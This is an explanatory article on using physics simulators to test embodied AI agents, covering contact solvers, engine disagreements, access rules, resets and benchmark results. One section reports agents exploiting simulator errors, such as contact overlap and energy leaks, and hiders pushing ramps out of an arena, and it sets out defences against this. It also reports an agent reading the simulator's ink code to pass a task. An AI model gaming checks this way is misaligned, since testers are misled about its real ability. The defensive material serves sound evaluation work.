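# Physics-based simulation as a test of embodied agents: planning, physical reasoning and two-armed coordination

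## What a physics-based diagnostic is

A physics-based simulation test puts an AI system in control of a simulated robot, gives it a job such as clearing a table, and checks where the simulated objects end up. In *robosuite*, a toolkit for building simulated robot tasks, Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020) name limited access to hardware and poor reproducibility as obstacles to robotics research, and simulation eases both. The more ambitious use is diagnostic. Researchers want to infer from the pattern of successes and failures whether the system can plan over many steps, foresee physical effects such as tipping or sliding, and coordinate two arms.

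An *embodied agent* is a system that perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body such as a robot arm. A survey by the AEI Team, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), treats the closed loop between perception and action as the core of the field, since each action changes the world that the agent perceives next. An agent that knocks a cup off a kitchen counter has to continue with the cup on the floor, a problem that a program answering questions about a photograph of the kitchen never faces.

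The simulated world runs on a *physics engine*, software that computes how bodies move and touch in small time steps. Much of the work on robot arms uses MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released its source code in May 2022, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*.

Most agents in current tests are of two kinds. The older kind is a *policy*, a function, usually a trained neural network, that maps observations to robot actions. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Such policies commonly learn from recorded demonstrations. The newer kind is the *coding agent*, a language model that works by writing and running programs, in this case to control a robot. It might write a script that finds the cube in a camera image, run it, look at the next image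 and fix the script.

A coding agent also needs a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of action and feedback. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large test of coding agents on simulated robots, defines an agent as a model in a harness. It found that switching the harness could change a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points, so a score from such a test measures the model and harness together.

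### One attempt, step by step

A typical instruction is "put the cube in the bowl". *GIFT* (2026) quotes a similar one, "Pick the red block and place it into the green bowl", from LIBERO, a widely used suite of robot tasks. An *episode* is one attempt, from the initial scene to success, failure or the time limit. The numbers below come from the defaults and examples of robosuite and MuJoCo; other tests use different values.

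At the start of the episode, a program loads models of the table, the arm, the cube and the bowl, and a sampler places the loose objects at random, rejecting any placement in which they overlap. Random placement stops a policy from succeeding by replaying one memorised motion. Wang and colleagues instead use the same starting scene every time a task is run, so that they can compare agents, and different rules of access, on identical problems.

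The agent then receives an observation, which in robosuite can include the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, the pose of the gripper, and camera images. The toolkit can also provide the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

The agent then outputs an action. With a common type of controller, the action consists of six numbers for a small change in the hand's position and orientation, plus a command for the gripper. As Zhu and colleagues describe, a controller translates the action into joint torques and passes them to the physics engine. The agent therefore does not have to work out how hard each motor should push.

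At each physics step, the engine starts from a complete description of the world, called its state. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter lists this as the time, the positions, the velocities and the internal state of any actuators that have one. The engine uses the state and the torques to compute every acceleration, including the effect of contact forces between the fingers and the cube, and then moves the world forward by one time step. The default time step is 0.002 seconds, according to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*. In robosuite's examples the agent acts 20 times per simulated second, so at that default the engine takes 25 physics steps per action.

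The agent then receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the limit, which in robosuite's example is 200 actions (ten simulated seconds). A cube released five centimetres above the bowl lands after about a tenth of a second. That is some fifty physics steps but only two actions, so the agent can do almost nothing about where the cube goes once the gripper opens. If the agent misjudged the release point, it finds out from a later image and must use the remaining time to pick the cube up again.

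A *success predicate* is a programmed rule that reads the simulator's state to decide whether the agent did the task. LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds its rules from simple statements such as In(A, B) or Open(X), and combines them when a task has several requirements. For putting the cube in the bowl, In(cube, bowl) is enough. LIBERO stops the simulation once every statement holds. Tasks in robosuite run for the full number of steps whether or not the arm has succeeded, so a cube can land in the bowl and come out again before the episode ends.

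The last step is to compute a score, usually the share of episodes that end in success. *GIFT* runs 50 episodes for each instruction, a common procedure for trained policies. Wang and colleagues give each coding agent one attempt per test across hundreds of tasks, which measures breadth better but reliability on any one task less well.

Liu and colleagues write the same procedure as a finite-horizon Markov decision process with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* that gives the next state, and a horizon *H*, the maximum number of steps. A task adds a distribution μ₀ over initial scenes and a goal predicate *g*: *S* → {0, 1}. The success rate estimates the probability that *g* reaches 1 within *H* steps when the agent chooses the actions. The agent generally receives observations, not the full state.

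Coding agents go through the same cycle using a small set of commands. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another test for language models in simulated robots, provides four: "describe" returns the task and the robot's specification, "observe" returns the permitted observations, "step" applies an action and advances the physics, and "finish" ends the episode. A separate evaluator then checks the result.

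### Ranking systems and locating abilities

A *benchmark* ranks systems by running them on the same tasks and comparing their total scores. A *diagnostic* is meant to show which abilities a system has or lacks, which is harder. Suppose two policies each put the cube in the bowl 60% of the time. One goes to the wrong bowl whenever the scene contains two. The other always picks the right bowl but sometimes drops the cube on the way. Their benchmark scores would be equal, although the two policies need quite different fixes.

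This is a common complaint in recent papers. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), a report on a model for robots, objects that broad test platforms show whether a model succeeded but not why it failed. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that testing many abilities does not help by itself, because a task that needs perception, planning and action may still produce only one overall score.

A diagnostic can help isolate the cause of a failure by varying one demand and holding everything else fixed. Every task in LIBERO's spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two identical bowls in different places, so the policy has to use the spatial description to choose between them. Other suites vary only the object or only the goal. A policy that copes with new objects but reaches for the wrong bowl in the spatial suite has trouble using spatial descriptions.

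Another remedy is to give agents one ability and see which failures remain. In one condition of *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where agents run experiments in a simulated laboratory, software carries out the physical operations for them. Agents that had failed then succeeded in many respects, whereas giving them the method, exact depth measurements or a motion planner had not been enough. This suggests that handling the apparatus was the main obstacle. The agents still made errors in reading instruments and deciding when to stop measuring.

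Neither remedy isolates an ability completely. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which tests several physical capabilities together, reports that scoring components separately reveals weaknesses that an overall ranking would hide, but acknowledges that its current scores cannot fully distinguish a failure to acquire information from a failure to use it.

The underlying issue is *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A failure at the cube task counts against an agent's planning only if its vision, grip and time limit were all adequate. A success is better evidence, because everything the task required must have worked at least once, but it doesn't show abilities the task didn't require. For example, an arm can satisfy In(cube, bowl) without grasping the cube, by pushing it up the side of a shallow bowl until it falls in.

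### What "open-ended" means

Many of these tests are meant to measure *open-ended* ability. Here, "open-ended" means that there are too many possible tasks for an agent to practise them all, and that each task's goal can be reached in many ways.

With ten objects and ten places to put them, there are a hundred instructions of the form "put A in B" and about a million ordered sequences of three such instructions, even if the positions, lighting and weights of the objects stay the same. Liu and colleagues combine templates from descriptions of everyday human activity with the simulator's objects. This procedure can in principle generate unlimited tasks, but they release a fixed set of 130 for testing. Every practical test is a finite sample of this kind, and "open-ended" describes the full range of possible tasks. A high score on the sample supports a claim about the full range only if the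 agent did not learn the sampled tasks themselves and the sample resembles the rest.

The second part concerns the method, which the agent may choose. It can get the cube into the bowl by grasping it from above, grasping it from the side or pushing it, and all three pass a check that inspects only the final state. Wang and colleagues also let the agent choose the form of control. They fix the starting scene, the resources and the check on the result, but the agent can command the robot directly, write a control program or train a policy. This suits a test of problem solving because the designers need not foresee the solution. But an agent that succeeds in an unforeseen way may not have used the ability they meant to test.

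### A short history

Early AI planning programs of the late 1960s and 1970s worked in *blocks worlds*, idealised tabletops on which a program rearranged blocks into a required pattern. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Legal moves always worked in these worlds and blocks never slipped, so planners had to put actions in the right order but hardly had to deal with physics. Rodney Brooks and others later attacked the assumption behind this work. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks argued that robust behaviour could arise from a tight coupling of perception and action, without an elaborate internal model of the world.

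Simulating contact required better engines. *MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012) presented an engine that combined the accurate treatment of jointed bodies found in robotics software with a modern way of computing contact. From about 2015, deep learning made it practical to train policies directly from camera images, and standard simulated tasks multiplied. PHYRE (2019) posed physical puzzles. ALFRED, BEHAVIOR and similar suites moved to household chores, where, for example, a fridge must be open before the milk can go in, and robosuite and LIBERO standardised manipulation with robot arms. According to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), earlier work in this period often ran into the limits of models and simulators, and the central question now is whether a test can expose the specific reasons for a failure.

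Language models were first used in embodied agents as planners. Systems such as SayCan and Code as Policies, both from 2022, used them to select ready-made robot skills or to write short programs that called those skills. In 2025, as Chen and colleagues recount, EmbodiedEval and EmbodiedBench tested general-purpose models that take both images and text on a range of simulated tasks. By late 2026 such tests had grown large. *Embodied First Exam* contains 1,156 tasks on 47 robots, and it tests the same models that people use to write ordinary software.

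### From a simulated success to a claim about ability

When In(cube, bowl) evaluates to true, the result directly shows only that numbers in a computer's memory meet a condition. Concluding that the agent can plan, or that it could help in a kitchen, requires a chain of further inferences.

The simulated physics must be close enough to real physics that a grip that holds in the simulator would also hold on a table. The agent's access also matters, because exact object positions or unlimited retries change the task and usually make it easier. The task must require the ability being tested. Putting one cube in one bowl, for example, requires almost no planning. Finally, the score must count the right outcomes over enough attempts.

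Even a sound score covers only the simulated tasks that produced it. Extending the score to real robots is a separate inference. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes diagnosis at scale, which simulation supports, from claims about deployment, which need physical trials. Extending the score to new tasks is another inference, since a robot that performs well in a laboratory on the tasks its designers chose may still fail on others. Errors early in this chain also affect every later step. If the simulated fingers hold the cube too well, a stricter success rule or another thousand episodes will only give a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

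## How a physics engine computes contact, and where it goes wrong

How realistically a simulated gripper holds a cube depends mostly on how the engine computes contact. An arm moving through empty air is comparatively easy to simulate. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that catch as surfaces slide. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) describe direct simulation of these processes as intractable at the scale of a robot. Engines instead reproduce the two visible effects: solid bodies do not pass through each other, and sliding bodies lose energy.

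### One time step

Let *q* stand for the positions in the engine's state (the robot's joint angles and the position and orientation of every loose object) and *v* for the matching velocities. Newton's second law for the whole scene is then one equation:

*M a* + *b* = *u* + *J*ᵀ*f*

Here *a* is the list of accelerations. The mass matrix *M* describes how strongly each joint or object resists acceleration, including how a swinging upper arm drags the forearm along. The term *b* combines gravity with centrifugal and Coriolis effects, *u* is the list of motor torques, and *f* is the list of contact forces. The matrix *J*ᵀ converts a force at a fingertip into its effect on each joint.

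At the start of a step of length *h*, the engine can compute everything in this equation except *a* and *f*. It therefore begins with the *free velocity*, the velocity that each body would reach by the end of the step if nothing touched anything:

*v*_free = *v* + *h M*⁻¹(*u* − *b*)

For a cube at rest on a table and a step of 2 milliseconds, this comes to about 2 cm per second downward.

The engine next searches for bodies that touch or nearly touch, a step called collision detection. For each pair it computes a contact point, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces (the *normal*) and a signed distance *d*, which is negative when the bodies overlap. This step can already introduce errors. Fast methods work on convex shapes, which have no hollows, and MuJoCo replaces any other mesh with its convex hull, according to its *Computation* chapter. The hull is roughly the shape that shrink-wrap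 would form around the mesh. A bowl's hull has a flat top, so the cube from the earlier example would rest on that invisible surface instead of falling in. Designers avoid this by building the bowl from many convex pieces. Newer engines such as Newton can also handle hollow meshes directly, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was right in every test case.

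The contact solver then finds *f*, and the engine moves the world forward. Most engines use *semi-implicit Euler* integration, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

*v*′ = *v*_free + *h M*⁻¹*J*ᵀ*f*,  *q*′ = *q* + *h v*′

### Contact as a spring

The simplest way to find *f*, called the *penalty method*, is to put an imaginary spring at each contact that pushes back in proportion to the overlap. A 0.1 kg block weighs 0.98 newtons. If it rests on a spring with a stiffness *k* of 10,000 newtons per metre, it compresses the spring by *mg*/*k*, or about 0.1 mm, which is too little to notice on screen.

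The trouble is that the block can also bounce on this spring, at ω = √(*k*/*m*) ≈ 316 radians per second, or about fifty bounces a second. Without damping, one semi-implicit Euler step changes the block's velocity *v* and its displacement *x* from the resting depth as follows:

*v*′ = *v* − *h*ω²*x*,  *x*′ = *x* + *h v*′

Written as a matrix, this step has determinant 1 and trace 2 − *h*²ω². Errors stay bounded only while the trace lies between −2 and 2, so *h* must be below 2/ω, which is about 6.3 milliseconds for this block.

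A simulation with 120 steps a second has steps of 8.3 milliseconds, which is over the limit. Suppose the block starts at rest, exactly on the surface. With no overlap, the spring exerts no force during the first step, and the block falls 0.7 mm into the table, seven times its resting depth. In the second step the spring pushes back with seven times the block's weight for the full 8.3 milliseconds. The block leaves the table at 0.4 metres per second and rises about 9 mm into the air.

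A softer spring would prevent this instability, but the block would sink further. An object that sinks by a depth δ under its own weight needs a time step *h* < 2√(δ/*g*), whatever its mass. For a depth of 0.01 mm, the steps have to be about 2 milliseconds or less. MuJoCo's developers trace the instability to calculating the spring force without accounting for the other forces on the block, so each step introduces an error that the next has to correct.

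One remedy is to compute the spring force at the end of the step instead of the beginning. MuJoCo gained an integrator of this kind in September 2026. It replaces the mass matrix *M* with *M* + *hD* + *h*²*K*, where *h* is the length of the step, *D* holds the damping and *K* the stiffness. By this formula, the block at 120 steps a second would respond as if it had a mass of 0.79 kg instead of 0.1 kg, which is enough to stop the jump. The method also adds damping, which grows with *h*.

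### Solving for the force

Most robotics engines take another route and treat the contact force as an unknown. The solver looks for a force that leads to an acceptable velocity at the end of the step. In the strict version, which gives *hard contact*, the force along the normal, *f*ₙ, and the velocity along the normal, *v*′ₙ, must satisfy

0 ≤ *d*/*h* + *v*′ₙ ⟂ *f*ₙ ≥ 0

The sign ⟂ denotes a *complementarity* condition, meaning that at least one of the two quantities is zero. Either the bodies end the step apart and exert no force on each other, or they end it exactly touching. The resting block must end the step with zero velocity, so the solver immediately gets *f*ₙ = *mg* = 0.98 newtons. The result is the same with a time step of 2 or 8.3 milliseconds because the model has no spring, and so no bounce for the time step to resolve.

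Coulomb's law limits the friction force along the surface, *f*ₜ, to ‖*f*ₜ‖ ≤ μ*f*ₙ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. While the surfaces stick, friction can take any value up to this limit. Once they slide, it stays at the limit and points against the motion. A gripper holding a 0.1 kg cube between two fingers with μ = 0.5 must press with at least 0.98 newtons per finger, because the two friction forces must together support the cube's weight.

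Hard contact becomes difficult to compute when several contacts with friction interact, because each pressing force limits the friction at its contact, and that friction can change the pressing forces elsewhere. Beker and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for this problem. The solution may also not be unique. If a box rests on four corners, the equations fix the total force but not how the corners share it, and with friction there can be several valid motions. The details of the solver then determine which solution the simulation produces.

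*Impulse solvers* find an approximate answer quickly. An impulse is a force multiplied by the length of the time step. The solver visits the contacts in turn, corrects the impulse at each while holding the others fixed, and repeats these sweeps until it reaches its time limit. Bullet works this way. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), it is one of several engines that grew out of animation and games, where plausible motion mattered more than accurate contact. If the solver stops early, the forces respect the friction limit but may be wrong. Convergence is slow when masses differ greatly, as when a robot arm presses on a light object. Still, MuJoCo's developers found that ten sweeps were enough for typical robot models when they applied the method to their own, easier version of the problem.

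That version softens the contact conditions until the problem is convex, meaning it has a single best answer that standard methods can find reliably. Drake, another robotics engine, does something similar. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* page describes the same trade-off, in which the engine accepts small violations of the contact conditions in exchange for stability at large time steps.

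One drawback of softening contact is that sliding objects lift off the surface. In the basic convex version, the separation speed at a sliding contact equals the friction coefficient *μ* times the sliding speed *v*. With *μ* = 0.5 and a time step *h* of 2 milliseconds, a box sliding at 10 cm per second rises until it hovers *hμv*, or about 0.1 mm, above the table. Kurtz and Castro (2025) add in *CENIC* that in MuJoCo and in Drake's standard solver this gap also depends on the damping of the contact, so a shorter time step does not remove it. MuJoCo's developers reply that real materials are soft too, and that an object pressed into a soft surface should rise a little as it starts to slide. Their argument is reasonable for a rubber fingertip but weaker for a steel tray.

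The other drawback matters more for manipulation. Softened friction produces a force only in response to some motion, so a pen between two fingers slips slowly downward however hard the fingers press. In Kurtz and Castro's formula for this kind of friction, the slip depends on a tolerance speed, below which a contact counts as sticking. If a grip uses half of its friction limit, the object slips at 0.58 times the tolerance. With their tolerance of 0.1 mm per second, it slips 0.6 mm during a ten-second episode. With a tolerance of 1 cm per second, the default in one biomechanics simulator, it would slip almost 6 cm and probably fall. MuJoCo offers an extra pass that suppresses the slip, but its developers warn that this can cause instability when many contacts interact.

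Many engines also simplify the equations by replacing the circular friction limit with a pyramid. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) credits the idea to a 1997 paper by Anitescu and Potra. With a four-sided pyramid inside the true limit, the maximum friction along the diagonals is only about 71% of that along the axes, so a grip can hold in one direction and slip in another.

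Long time steps cause errors with any solver. An object dropped from 20 cm lands at about 2 metres per second and moves 4 mm in a 2-millisecond step, so a thin spatula can pass through the 1 mm floor of a bin between collision checks. Kurtz and Castro tested a scene in which a robot drops utensils into a thin-walled bin and then tips them onto a wire dish rack. Their method estimates the error of each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. It removed the pass-through and rattling seen with fixed steps and still ran at more than three times real-time speed.

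### Where the approximations are worst

Tight insertion is hard to simulate accurately because the permitted overlap can exceed the clearance. A push of 10 newtons against the spring above produces an overlap of 1 mm, so a simulated peg could enter a hole that is slightly too small for it. A round hole built from convex pieces is also only approximately round.

Soft fingertips touch an object over a patch, whereas MuJoCo places forces at points, so a cube held at one point on each side can swing freely about the line between them. MuJoCo can add friction against twisting to imitate the patch, but it assumes that every material recovers its shape before the next contact. Drake and Newton offer a closer approximation, *hydroelastic* contact, which computes pressure over the patch.

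Cloth needs many small elements joined by stiff springs, so the simulation again needs very small time steps. Researchers therefore often use specialised simulators. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists SoftGym for deformable objects and Genesis for combining several kinds of physics. Liquids and fracture are even less like rigid-body contact. MuJoCo computes the drag of a surrounding fluid on a moving body but does not model water pouring into a cup. It also fixes the list of bodies before the simulation starts, so an egg can crack only if its designer has built it from joined pieces.

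### How much engines disagree

The choice of physics engine can determine whether an agent appears able to hold an object. *GS-Playground* (2026) tested a simulated Franka Panda arm that grasped a cube, a ball and a bottle and shook each one violently, with 30 trials per object. With MuJoCo's two standard configurations, the arm dropped the object in all 90 trials at time steps of both 2 and 10 milliseconds. With MuJoCo's extra anti-slip pass, it kept hold in 4 of 90 trials at the shorter step and none at the longer. With Genesis, it kept hold in 60 of 90 at both steps, and with *GS-Playground*'s own engine, in all 90.

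This test shows that identical shaking can produce opposite results in different engines, but without a real arm for comparison, it does not establish which engine is right. The test also favours a hard grip, the property the developers built their engine to provide. Genesis formulates contact much as MuJoCo does, so much of the gap between them probably comes from settings and implementation.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, recorded a real two-armed robot handling five objects and replayed the commands in MuJoCo, in a GPU version of MuJoCo's solver running under Newton, and in PhysX, which handles contact differently. The objects moved freely, with no hidden attachment to the gripper. PhysX reproduced three of the recorded interactions only after the researchers adjusted its contact and damping settings, and the gain in accuracy varied from case to case. A coefficient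 fitted in one engine is therefore partly a correction for that engine and may not describe the object. The comparison covers only motion because the researchers had no measurements of real contact forces.

In a separate replay of a recording of human-operated arms, the simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by 0.006 to 0.035 radians, depending on the joint. An error of 0.035 radians at the shoulder would displace a hand 60 cm away by about 2 cm, which is small enough for reaching a bowl but too large for putting a key in a keyhole.

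*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey, concluded from its own tests that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit, SimuGuard, traced faulty contacts in RoboTwin, a widely used suite of two-armed tasks, to one constant in the physics engine. Success on tasks with containers rose after the auditors corrected the constant, which showed that the engine had been lowering the policies' scores.

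### How agents exploit errors, and the defences

Errors can also work in an agent's favour, even if the agent doesn't understand the engine, because training and trial-and-error search both keep whatever scores well in the simulator. Suppose a hundred ways of moving the cube are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. The one that scores best will, on average, be overrated by about 2.5σ, and by more if the search tries more ways.

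Overlap is an especially useful error for an agent to exploit. The hard-contact condition above requires an overlap to disappear within one step. If an agent presses a cube 5 mm into the table and the step is 2 milliseconds, the solver must push the cube out at 2.5 metres per second, fast enough to throw it 32 cm into the air. Bullet and other engines correct only a fraction of the overlap per step. If that fraction is one fifth, the cube would rise about 1.3 cm, which may still be enough to clear the rim of a shallow bowl.

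The best-known cases predate coding agents. In 1994 Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, warned that evolution would find any bug that let energy leak into the simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Without being told it was possible, the hiders learned to exploit the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, where the seekers could not use them. Coding agents can run the same kind of search deliberately, by writing a script that tries hundreds of pushes and keeps the ones that work.

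The most direct defence is to check for overlap. The engine already computes a signed distance for every contact, so the test software can reject any episode in which that distance falls below, say, −2 mm. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a test in which coding agents build physical scenes, uses a broader check. A second agent reads the submitted program, traces how it produces each motion, and measures gravity, mass, contact and support. This can catch an object that moves because a script changed its position. Chen and colleagues prevent such moves by letting actions take effect only through the robot's declared controllers and the task's own mechanisms.

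A *stability window* requires the conditions for success to hold for a set time. Song and colleagues use one second, or 500 consecutive steps of 2 milliseconds each. This rules out a stack of three blocks that is already toppling when it first meets the conditions, and it would also rule out a cube flying through the bowl. It does not rule out stable errors, such as a cube lodged inside the bowl's wall.

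To guard against tampering, the tester can record the agent's commands and replay them in a separate process, from the same starting state, in a clean copy of the simulator that the agent could not modify. *ChronoAgentic* (2026), a system in which language models write simulations, has a related safeguard. It fixes the exact build of the simulator, verifies where it came from, and runs the physics without graphics to collect data for numerical checks. However, a replay with the same engine and settings will repeat any exploit of the physics, so the tester has to change the time step or the engine to expose one. Even then, a failed replay is weak evidence of an exploit, because small differences in contact grow quickly and a legitimate grasp may fail too. Rerunning the agent many times under the changed physics gives a fairer comparison, because the agent can react to what happens.

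Testers also need to log the engine's warnings. When MuJoCo detects that a simulation has diverged, it resets the state and raises a warning. If the test software ignores that warning, an agent that causes the divergence gets to start again partway through its attempt.

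## What the agent may see, undo and call

An accidental restart of this kind can change a result considerably, because a second try is among the most useful things a tester can give an agent. Many testers allow retries on purpose. Their tests also differ in what the agent can observe, whether the simulated clock waits while the agent thinks, and which commands the robot accepts. For example, two tests might both give the instruction "put the cube in the bowl". In the first, the agent has the cube's exact coordinates, a ready-made grasping function and unlimited attempts. In the second, it has a camera image, control of the arm's seven joints and one attempt. The same model could pass the first test nearly every time and the second almost never.

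*Privileged access* gives the agent exact simulator state or unlimited resets, which it would not have on a real robot. Under *sensor-only access*, the agent gets only what a real robot's cameras and joint sensors would report. The *control interface* is the level at which the agent commands the robot, from motor torques up to ready-made skills. Success rates depend on access and control interface as well as on the model and its harness. Comparing two success rates shows the effect of one of these factors only if the others were the same in both tests.

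### One task, three sets of rules

Wang and colleagues designed *Embodied First Exam* around such comparisons. Agents can attempt each of its 1,156 tasks in up to three settings, which share a success rule and a time limit of 30 minutes to four hours, depending on the task.

In the Privileged Setting, the simulator runs inside the agent's workspace. The agent can read the position of every object, reset the scene as often as it likes and try out plans. For most tasks it then submits a recording of low-level robot commands, which the exam grades by replaying them in a clean copy of the simulator.

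In the Standard Setting, the simulator runs where the agent cannot access it directly, and the agent interacts with it through a few calls. One call returns camera images and joint readings. Another carries out a short sequence of movements and returns a video. No call returns the position of an object. The simulation pauses between calls, but the agent cannot undo its actions unless the task allows resets. Nine of the exam's 35 task groups allow between 3 and 50 resets each.

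The Realtime Setting offers the same calls, but the simulation keeps running while the agent thinks. Wang and colleagues use it only for tasks with moving objects or opponents, such as catching a ball.

They report results on a core set of 456 hard tasks. To build it, they removed tasks that they judged easy and tasks that a screening model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved, except where the creators of a task group asked to keep them. The four best of the eight agents scored as follows:

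| Agent | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity CLI | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro in Claude Code | 10% | 38% | 7% |

The columns cover different numbers of tasks, so the fairest comparison uses the 391 tasks that have both a Privileged and a Standard version. On these, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with privileged access and 30% with sensors only. It failed the Standard version of 191 of the 303 tasks it solved with privileged access, and it solved the Standard version of only 4 tasks that it failed with privileged access.

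The Privileged score is therefore an approximate ceiling on what the same agent can do with sensors. This ceiling applies to a set of tasks, not to each task, since Gemini 4 Argon solved 18 tasks only in the Standard Setting. A privileged success shows that the task is physically possible in that simulator and that the agent can find commands that complete it. It is weaker evidence of a skill, because in most tasks the answer is one fixed list of commands for one fixed starting scene. The same list would probably miss a cube that had been moved two centimetres.

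An agent can also succeed by studying the simulator. In one privileged task, a robot arm had to write a character in cursive script. GPT-6 Astra read the code that determines how the simulated brush leaves ink, wrote a program that reproduced it and used that program to fit three strokes. It submitted a passing answer after four minutes. The engineering is impressive, but a robot using a real brush would have no such code to read. In a similar Standard task, the same model practised on a spare sheet, wrote five strokes and then spent 38 minutes retouching them. It failed, partly because the inked path had become too long.

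A failure in the Privileged setting is better evidence of inability than a failure in the Standard setting, but it can have other causes. GPT-6 Astra ran out of time on a furniture-assembly task after pressing the parts together, sliding in the shelf and driving the first bolt. Its hex key turned only 120 degrees per insertion, so a single bolt took 40 minutes, and the second was still 3.7 mm short at the three-hour limit. Gemini 4 Argon's 43% is probably too low as a ceiling, because Google's content filter cut off the session in 108 of the 221 failed Privileged attempts that Wang and colleagues examined. The exam also has 392 tasks with no reference solution, so nobody has shown that they are solvable in every setting.

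### Exact positions and second chances

The Privileged and Standard settings differ in several ways, so the gap between 77% and 30% cannot be attributed to any one missing feature. Wang and colleagues therefore ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex again, adding one or two privileged features to the sensor-only interface. The baseline for these runs is 28% rather than 30% because they use the Realtime version, not the Standard one, of the 50 tasks (out of 391) in which timing is essential.

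A call that returns the exact state of every object raised the success rate from 28% to 45%. Unlimited resets and the ability to save and restore the simulator's state raised it from 28% to 53%. All of these together raised it to 68%. The state call added 15 points even when the agent could retry, so misjudging where things are and getting only one try seem to be partly separate problems. Part of the remaining gap to 77% may come from other privileges, such as advancing the physics one step at a time and calling the simulator's own planning routines.

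Resets change what a score means. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the agent keeps trying until the software reports a success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would pass 64% of such tests if it had 20 attempts at each. Saved states help even more on longer tasks. If each step of a five-step task works 60% of the time, the whole sequence works in about 8% of attempts. An agent that has to start over after every failure will try about 30 steps on average before it finishes, compared with about eight if it can return to the moment before the failed step.

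GPT-6 Astra used saved states in this way. Of its successes in the run with resets, 14% came in the first episode and 66% in an episode that began from a saved state. A laboratory robot can often pick up a dropped cube and try again, but it cannot return to a saved state or retry with a glass it has broken. The score with resets therefore measures search more than reliability.

Resets also give the agent information. In a task where a humanoid dribbles a ball through a slalom, Gemini 4 Argon used the Privileged Setting to save exact states and test candidate kicks in eight parallel processes, and it passed all 13 checkpoints. With only sensors, it had to estimate the positions of the robot and the ball from a fixed camera, with a sideways error of about 9 cm. Its best episode passed four poles before time ran out.

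A less obvious advantage is that most Standard tests end the episode as soon as the success rule holds, which tells the agent it has succeeded. A real kitchen gives no such signal. When Wang and colleagues hid the signal in another run, GPT-6 Astra solved 31% of the 391 tasks, against 28% with it. The signal therefore matters little on average, and the small difference may just be variation between runs.

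### A clock that keeps running

A ball thrown one metre into the air returns to the thrower's hand in about 0.9 seconds, so a language model that takes five seconds to answer cannot catch it by looking at an image and then choosing a movement, even if it chooses well.

Pausing the simulator makes it possible to test models that are too slow for real-time control. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) paused it when language models directly controlled the motors of legged robots. They estimated that real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Without the pause, nearly every attempt would have failed because the models were too slow, and the test would have shown little else. A paused score is best read as an upper bound on real-time performance, or as a guess about what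 the same model could do if it ran a few hundred times faster.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a running clock on the 54 tasks that have both paused and Realtime versions. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of them with the simulation paused and 17 with it running. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. The share of tests that none of the eight agents solved was 50% for the paused versions and 63% for the Realtime ones. With only 54 tests, a single result changes a score by about two percentage points. Some simulations need so much computation that they run at a fixed fraction of real time, such as half.

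Agents adapted to the Realtime setting by changing how they controlled the robot. Wang and colleagues had a separate coding agent label a random sample of 1,489 attempts. In 61% of the sampled Standard attempts, the model sent one short sequence of movements at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. In 97% of the sampled Realtime attempts, it wrote a program to control the robot. In a badminton match, for example, GPT-6 Astra's program located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. The model read the program's logs when play paused, revised the program and won 11–4.

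So a Realtime success mostly shows that an agent can write a fast controller in advance and improve it between rallies. It is weaker evidence that the model itself can react to events. This may also be why resets helped so much on the real-time tasks in the controlled runs. Resets raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on those tasks by 34 points, while exact object positions raised it by 8.

### Torques, programs and ready-made skills

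The functions a tester supplies also determine how much work is left for the agent. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied these functions while keeping the tasks fixed. They asked twelve language models to write programs for seven tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, and ran 100 trials per task at each level of help.

At the level with the most help, a program can get the exact position of the red cube, request a suitable grasp and call a function that moves the hand there. One level down, the functions are the same, but the positions come from real image-recognition software and contain errors. Below that, the convenient functions are gone, and the program has to find the cube's pixels in the image, turn depth readings into points in space, choose among proposed grasps, convert the chosen one into the robot's coordinates and solve for the joint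 angles. At the lowest level, the models also get no examples of how to use each function.

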